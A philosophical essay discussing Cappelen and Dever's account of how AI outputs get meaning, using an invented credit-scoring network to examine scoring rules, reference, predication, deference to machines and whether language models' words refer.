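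The flexible network does better on both measures, and this does not depend on the particular figures. If the true proportion of high-risk people in a group is *q*, the average Brier score for giving everyone *p* is 2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The average log loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log (1 − *p*), and setting its derivative to zero also gives *p* = *q*. So a network that can reach the true probabilities arrives at them whichever score the programmer picks. The choice of score affects the result only when a network falls short of those probabilities, perhaps because it is too simple or had too little training.

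Real networks do fall short, so the example is realistic. But it makes me doubt that the scores produce two meanings. It seems at least as natural to say that both networks' outputs mean "high risk", and that one network is wrong about the risky speculators and the other about the safe ones. A better fit doesn't rule this out, because some contrived description will always fit better. For example, the network that ignores speculation matches "high-risk non-speculator" perfectly.

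Cappelen and Dever can also appeal to the number of speculators and the bank's lending policy. These facts matter if, as on the interpreter's knowledge principle, the right content is the one from which readers learn most. Suppose the network that flags every speculator is right about everybody else. If the bank sees two speculators a year, its staff can read the output as "high risk" and almost always be right. If half the applicants are speculators, that reading is wrong about three applicants in ten, and the longer description starts to look better. A bank that refuses speculators on principle can act directly on the longer description. A bank willing to lend to sound speculators needs to know who is high risk, and would have little use for an output that grouped all speculators together.

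### One program at two banks

If lending policy can help determine the content, then two banks could install the same program, give it the same form and get outputs with different meanings. Externalists shouldn't reject this without argument, because they already accept that "water" can mean different things when used by two people who are internally alike. Cappelen and Dever discuss copies of one system in Oslo and Austin. In a footnote to the later chapter, they ask whether copies of a network on different computers even count as internal duplicates.

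If two lenders' copies of a classifier keep learning from local borrowers after installation, the copies acquire different histories, and Kripke's theory gives us some reason to expect their contents to diverge. If the copies are frozen, they share their whole training history, and the machine version of Kripke's theory gives them the same content. Their contents could then differ only because their readers have different interests, which is harder to believe. Credit agencies sell the same score to many lenders. If its meaning changed with each lender's policy, a loan officer who changed banks would have to learn it again, and two banks that seemed to disagree about an applicant might not actually disagree.

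Much of the idea's appeal may come from confusing the probability with the verdict. Suppose both banks get the figure 0.4 for a speculator, but one refuses anyone above 0.25 and the other refuses anyone above 0.5. The first bank's "high risk" label applies to some people the second bank's doesn't, and in that sense a bank's policy helps determine what the verdict means. But the figure 0.4 can mean the same thing at both banks.

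### When the target moves

Anchoring works best when training has an end, but many systems keep learning. Cappelen and Dever's example is a cancer detector that revises its own categories. Suppose doctors label the first scans, and the system then regroups them based on what happens to the patients. It stops flagging some slow-growing tumours that never do harm and starts flagging growths the doctors had labelled benign. The new grouping may reflect a discovery about cancer, or the system's output may now be about something else, such as dangerous growths in general.

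On Kripke's theory, a word can keep its reference when people change their minds about what it applies to. People once classed whales as fish, and when they stopped, they were still talking about whales. But a word's reference can also change. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and that Marco Polo, who meant to use it as others did, applied it to the island. The name now refers to the island, even though an unbroken chain of use leads back to the mainland. Philosophers still disagree about how to amend the theory to handle such cases, and the machine version doesn't settle the detector's case either. We could treat the content as fixed once the doctors' labels run out, but that seems arbitrary for a system whose designers wanted it to improve on the doctors. If we let the content change with every revision, it is hard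 to see how a revision could be a mistake.

The closing chapter of *Making AI Intelligible* describes a more extreme case, a loan system whose goal changes. The system first predicts which applicants will default, then which defaults will be costly. This is a sensible change, since a borrower who misses only the last payment costs the bank very little. Its target then becomes the health of the bank as a whole, and finally a score that the system sets for itself. If the original training still fixes the content, the output means "will default" throughout, and the system gets worse at predicting default while perhaps becoming more useful to the bank. If the content changes with the target, we can put it into words for the first few steps, but by the final step we may have no words for it and no independent standard for calling an output wrong.

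One reply is that people do this too. A client hires a financial adviser to pick shares that will go up, but the adviser comes to think the client should worry about her pension instead, and changes her recommendations. Nobody finds the adviser unintelligible as a result. This reply seems right about the early steps, and it shows that goals can shift without a shift in meaning. When the adviser says "this is a good investment", the words keep their ordinary meaning whatever her goal, because she shares them with millions of other speakers. The client can also ask her what she has in mind. The loan system has no community of speakers to keep the meaning of its output stable, and by the last step the comparison doesn't help much.

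### Could the outputs be only evidence?

Because the content is unclear in so many cases, one might prefer to do without it. On the evidence-only view, a bank should treat SmartCredit's output as a sailor treats a falling barometer. If seven in ten past applicants with this output defaulted, the bank knows how likely the next one is to default and needn't ask what the output means.

Cappelen and Dever answer with adversarial images, which are pictures altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. In a well-known example, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled an almost identical photograph a gibbon with great confidence. A network can thus have an excellent record on ordinary pictures and fail on pictures that look the same to us, so we can't judge from its record alone how far to rely on it.

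This is a good reason to want to know more about the network, but I don't think it refutes the evidence-only view. A defender of that view can reply that a barometer also misleads in a pressurised cabin, and that we explain this by saying how barometers work and where they stop being reliable, without saying that the barometer meant anything. But the defender can't say that the network made a mistake about the panda. On this view, the output was misleading evidence, and any mistake was made by whoever relied on it. Lucie could still complain about the bank, but not that SmartCredit had misjudged her.

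Adversarial images are also a problem for Cappelen and Dever's theory. If a change that we can't see turns "panda" into "gibbon", the network may have been responding all along to some fine pattern in the pixels that the training pictures of pandas shared, rather than to what we think of as the look of a panda. If its labels mean such patterns, "gibbon" is not an error, because the network has classified the altered photograph's pattern correctly. Training alone doesn't exclude this reading, for the same reason that it didn't exclude the contrived descriptions of SmartCredit's applicants. To exclude it, Cappelen and Dever must appeal to the labeller's intention or to the fact that people who read the output as "panda" learn about pandas from it.

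They can probably rely on the second of these when nobody is tampering with the pictures, but loan applicants have a motive to tamper with their forms. If applicants found out that some harmless-looking change to the form turned "high risk" into "low risk", the bank's staff would soon learn very little from either verdict. That is a problem because what the staff learn from the verdicts is supposed to help determine what the verdicts mean.

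## Names, predication and meanings taken from others

Suppose training has given one of SmartCredit's outputs the meaning "high risk". Something must still make the verdict about Lucie. Something must also apply "high risk" to her, because a name next to a category could just be two items on a list.

### Who the verdict is about

*Making AI Intelligible* considers one option on which the verdict is about whoever satisfies C, the data SmartCredit has on the applicant. This works as long as the data are correct and fit only one person. But suppose a clerk leaves a zero off Lucie's income, and the figures happen to match a man in another city. The verdict would then be about him, and might be true. If the figures matched nobody, it would be about nobody. Lucie would want to say that the bank had reached a wrong verdict about her from wrong figures, but on this option she couldn't.

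Gareth Evans, who raised the Madagascar problem for Kripke's theory, offered a better model. People keep what they learn about a person together in what philosophers now call a mental file. On Evans's view, even a file with many mistakes is about its dominant causal source, roughly the person or thing that most of the information came from. Apart from the clerk's slip, C came from Lucie's earning, borrowing and form-filling, so C is about her. This theory needs little abstraction, because a bank record can have a causal source just as a memory can.

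Evans thought dominance depended on how much of a person's life the information covered and why the speaker was interested in that person, as well as on the amount of information. If a thief has opened a dozen accounts in Lucie's name, most of the figures in her bank file may come from the thief's borrowing, and counting entries would make the file about the thief. But the bank keeps the file to decide whether to lend to the woman who applied, which is a reason to treat Lucie as the dominant source and the verdict as a mistake about her.

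The dominant source can change over time. In an example of Evans's that Cappelen and Dever take up, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves a Scottish village. Some fifty years later a hermit settles over the hill. The few old villagers who remember the youth mistake the hermit for him and call the hermit "Turnip", and younger villagers pick up the name. When the old villagers use it, it still refers to the youth, and if they learned the truth they would say the hermit wasn't Turnip after all. Once the old villagers have died, nearly everything the remaining speakers associate with the name comes from the hermit, and it can become his name without anybody deciding it should.

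Cappelen and Dever describe a similar drift in an economic forecaster that starts out being about the United States and ends up being about California. Users' interests could bring this about. Suppose California publishes its figures sooner and in more detail than other states, until they make up most of the system's input and its forecasts match California's growth better than the country's. If its readers are federal officials who treat every departure from national growth as an error, it still seems to be forecasting the American economy, but badly. If they are investors who keep paying for it because it is so good on California, it seems to be forecasting California, even though the data and computations could be the same in both cases.

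In Evans's theory, the interests belong to the person who keeps the file. The forecaster has no obvious interests, so the machine version of the theory relies on those of its users, much as the interpreter's knowledge principle relies on the reader's knowledge instead of the speaker's. The drawback is that a vendor could excuse a bad forecast by claiming that the system's subject had changed. If the vendor said that the system had been about California since March, federal officials would rightly object.

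### What joins "Lucie" to "high risk"

The philosophers Scott Soames and Peter Hanks think that predication is something people do. A loan officer who judges that Lucie is high risk predicates that property of her. On Hanks's version, the act commits him to her being high risk. It is like putting Lucie in a pile marked "high risk", and he has made a mistake if she doesn't belong there. Soames's version is more neutral, so someone who merely wonders whether Lucie is high risk also predicates that property of her.

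It isn't obvious that a neural network performs acts. Cappelen and Dever therefore ask what makes a human act count as predication. They suggest that it is the act's teleofunction, which is what the act is designed, trained or selected to do. They hypothesise that an act counts as predication if its teleofunction is to produce judgements that guide action. A machine's output could have that teleofunction whether or not the machine has a mind.

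An account of predication must allow for failure, and functions do this because a thing can have a function without performing it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses the familiar example of a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. Because the frog's eyes, brain and tongue have the function of catching flies, we can say that it mistook the dirt for a fly. Similarly, a verdict that nobody at the bank reads still has the function of guiding a decision. A list of applicants printed beside a list of risk categories has no such function, even if "Lucie" and "high risk" appear on the same line.

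The hypothesis faces a problem if the bank has automated its refusals. The bank turned Lucie down within minutes, perhaps before any employee had made a judgement. If the computer's refusal counts as a judgement, then the concept of judgement must be abstracted from the human case too. If guiding action is enough without a judgement, then a thermostat that switches on the boiler comes close to predicating "cold" of the living room.

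The frog's functions came from evolution, but a machine's functions could have several sources. They might come from the intentions of the designers, who built SmartCredit to identify applicants the bank should refuse. They might come from the system's persistence, if banks keep and copy the networks that produce useful verdicts and scrap the rest. Or the function might belong to the human-AI pair. The bank's staff and SmartCredit produce loan decisions together, and SmartCredit's function is to supply the verdicts.

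Cappelen and Dever leave the choice open, since they only want to show how one might abstract a theory of predication. The choice makes little difference in Lucie's case, because the designers wanted verdicts about risk, the bank keeps SmartCredit for those verdicts, and its staff base decisions on them. But the sources can diverge, for example if the designers meant to predict default but managers keep the network because it is good at finding customers who pay late and run up fees. The designers' intentions then support reading the output as "likely to default", while the managers' reason for keeping the network supports something like "profitable late payer".

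One can predicate a property of someone without asserting that she has it. On Soames's neutral version, an officer who says "if Lucie is high risk, we should ask for a guarantor" predicates high risk of her without asserting that she is high risk. Philosophers disagree about what assertion adds. Some say that one should assert only what one knows, others that an asserter takes on an obligation to defend the claim or withdraw it. SmartCredit may know nothing and can't defend anything, though the bank can. Cappelen and Dever don't settle whether AI systems assert, and don't need to, because a verdict can be true or false of Lucie without being an assertion. Cappelen has argued elsewhere that theorists could do without the category of assertion.

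### Experts, human and artificial

Speakers can rely on experts for what their words mean, as in Putnam's example of elms and beeches. In an example by Tyler Burge, a patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is a disease of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. If the patient's own understanding fixed what he meant by "arthritis", the word would also cover aches in the thigh, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct. The patient's belief about arthritis was false because his word had the meaning it has among people who know more.

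*Making AI Intelligible* raises the possibility that the expert could be a machine. Suppose radiologists come to accept a network's classification of growths over their own whenever the two conflict. They would be deferring to the network about meaning only if they also took its classifications to show which kind of growth their word had been about all along. Otherwise they are relying on it only for facts about the growths, much as a nurse might trust a thermometer over her own hand to check a patient's temperature without using it to settle what "fever" means.

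In their later chapter, Cappelen and Dever use the invented word "gloobish" to distinguish two ways of taking a meaning from a machine. People could define it as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference, because the machine is part of what the word means. Alternatively, if the system is in fact picking out some property P, "gloobish" could simply mean P, and the deference would only explain how the word came to mean it. They call this metasemantic deference. If engineers rewired the light to flash for rusty cars, rusty cars would become gloobish under semantic deference, whereas under metasemantic deference the word would apply to the same things as before and the light would no longer detect them.

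Semantic deference is easy but gives us very little. Anyone can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek, but someone who knows no Greek learns nothing about the poem by doing so. Metasemantic deference would add the machine's content to our language, but Cappelen and Dever doubt that we can always achieve it. Deferring to someone may partly involve thinking that they know more about the subject, and an AI system may know nothing. Even if it does, the relation that passes meanings between people may not pass them from a machine to people.

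The worry about knowledge may not be decisive. For a long time the metre was defined as the length of a metal bar kept near Paris, and people could use the bar as a sample without it having any knowledge of length. The things for which the red light flashes could serve as samples of P in the same way, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that we might learn an alien category from examples. This doesn't require us to respect the machine's opinion, but it brings back the difficulty that any set of samples shares many properties.

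Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if he relies on it as other people rely on memory. *Making AI Intelligible* considers extending this idea to AI, as an alternative to borrowing meanings. If a diagnostic network were part of a doctor's mind, she could have its concepts without deferring to it. But one would still have to explain what gives that part of her mind its content, and it would not help Lucie if SmartCredit were part of her bank manager's mind.

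### Contents that people have no words for

Deferring to a machine would be most useful when the machine has alien content, which people can't yet express. The system that looked for the reason people were dying younger might have found a factor of this kind. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that can redesign its own methods. It uses less and less natural projections and mixes spatial and political relations, until nobody can read its maps or translate them into anything readable.

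Eklund points out that these cases differ in kind. A word for the factor behind the deaths may be no stranger than Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things not observed before then. People might never master such a word, but it is still an ordinary predicate, and Eklund doesn't call a language alien for containing it. The map-maker might have no names or predicates at all. Instead of sentences, another system might have expressions that only constrain probabilities and have no truth conditions. Eklund complains that Cappelen and Dever don't ask whether such languages are possible. He believes they are, but notes that Donald Davidson thought nobody could understand how any sentence works without understanding predication. If Eklund is right, a theory of predication covers only some of what machines might express.

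When no human content matches the machine's, Cappelen and Dever suggest using the nearest one we have. A verbal description of a painting omits much of what the painting shows but still conveys part of it. Even contents of quite different kinds can correspond. On one view, "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, yet a listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will respond sensibly. Which human content is nearest depends on its purpose. A health department would want the description that best helped doctors find the people at risk, even if it left out a flock of migratory birds in which the system had found the same pattern.

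Cappelen and Dever apply this to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. We can't give a system exactly that rule unless it shares our concept of harm. If it doesn't, we can look among its own concepts for one whose content depends on facts about human flourishing.

### Do language models' words refer?

SmartCredit learned from files that clerks had labelled, but language models learn mostly from human writing, whose words already refer to things. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that this may be enough for a model's words to refer as well. In their example, Luke reads an article whose only sentence is the false claim that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and he repeats it. Luke knows nothing else about Peano but still refers to him, because the name's history connects it to Peano. A language model's "Peano" comes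 from text with the same sort of history. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast their view with Cappelen and Dever's because they find it plausible that the standard externalist theories apply to language models without modification.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history can't ground its reference by itself. An explanation of why "water" refers to H2O rather than to something else has to cite a difference between the two. The word's history distinguishes H2O from the liquid on Twin Earth, which played no part in that history, but not from oxygen, which was present whenever H2O was. Speakers' deference to chemists who reserve the word for pure samples of H2O might supply the missing difference. But chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment, and it is hard to see how speakers could defer to just the right uses without the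 beliefs that Mandelkern and Linzen's theory doesn't require.

This resembles the problem with SmartCredit, whose training cases had too many properties in common. It is a bigger problem for the underlying theory than for the claim about language models. English speakers already don't mean oxygen by "water", whatever the explanation for that is. If a model can take over the word along with its reference, nothing about the model has to rule out oxygen again.

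Whether it can do so depends on Kripke's condition that people who pick up a name must intend to keep its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen treat it as an open question whether models have such intentions. Ostertag doubts that they do, but accepts that there would be no barrier in principle if they did, or if reference didn't require deference. Cappelen and Max Deutsch have argued that it doesn't, and in *Going Whole Hog* Cappelen and Dever also credit ChatGPT with intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept neither way around the problem. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy answer Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, so they also disagree with the externalism on which Cappelen and Dever's method rests.

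Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), defend a weaker claim, that a model's words can refer derivatively, much as a photocopied letter does. This requires an appropriate causal chain from the original text to the output. Even a program that picks single words at random, in proportion to their frequency, can meet this condition for each word. When it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because it comes from texts in which people referred to him. But if the program's words happen to form a sentence, the sentence means no more than one the wind has blown into a sand dune. Lederman and Mahowald find it harder to explain how a model's new names for new things could refer, since there is no earlier use to copy. One explanation would be that such models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

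Grindrod argues that language models can use words meaningfully, in more than a derivative sense, without having intentions. Cappelen and Dever took from Evans the idea that information is about its causal source, while Grindrod uses Evans's later account, in which a community shares a body of information associated with a name. Producers add to this information by dealing directly with the thing named, while consumers rely on what producers have supplied, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". In Grindrod's view, language models can't be producers, but they qualify as consumers because they have clearly stored such information and can answer questions from it. Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which of several people called "Barbara" the speaker means. Grindrod drops this condition and suggests that the rest of the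 conversation could settle which person is meant.

It is harder to see why a model should be only a consumer if it can take readings from instruments, or run a program and examine the results. Suppose such a model finds a fault in some software and names it, and engineers learn the name from the model's report. The model then looks like the producer and the engineers like consumers.

Grindrod's other theory, which comes from Ruth Millikan, requires even less of the speaker's mind. On her view, people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and this history gives the word its meaning. If an ant traces a sentence in the sand by chance, the usefulness of the words doesn't explain why they appeared. Grindrod thinks usefulness does help explain why a language model produces a word, because the model has learned from a vast record of people using words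 for their purposes. Grindrod says this isn't true of a program that looks only at the preceding word, because its analysis is too shallow. But such a program also repeats patterns that exist because people found the words useful, so the difference may be one of degree.

Grindrod doubts that training on text alone gives a model mental states with content. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that content requires both a causal connection with the world and a function that concerns the world. They think models have the connection, since our own connection with Aristotle also runs through texts. The function is harder to find, because predicting the next word seems to concern only words. A model could become good at it by training on an artificial language that referred to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that fine-tuning can supply the function, for instance when people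 reward true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should determine whether a model has content.

The size of the fine-tuning stage seems a poor guide to whether it can fix meaning. A christening takes a few minutes and can fix what a name refers to for centuries. Fine-tuning is also a bigger part of training than it was, because developers now use long reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing working programs. Cappelen and Dever's hypothesis about predication may not even need training to supply the function, since the function might belong to the human-AI pair. If so, a chatbot that tells a loan officer "Lucie is high risk" can be predicating high risk of her because the officer relies on its answers when deciding on loans, even if its training taught it only to predict words.
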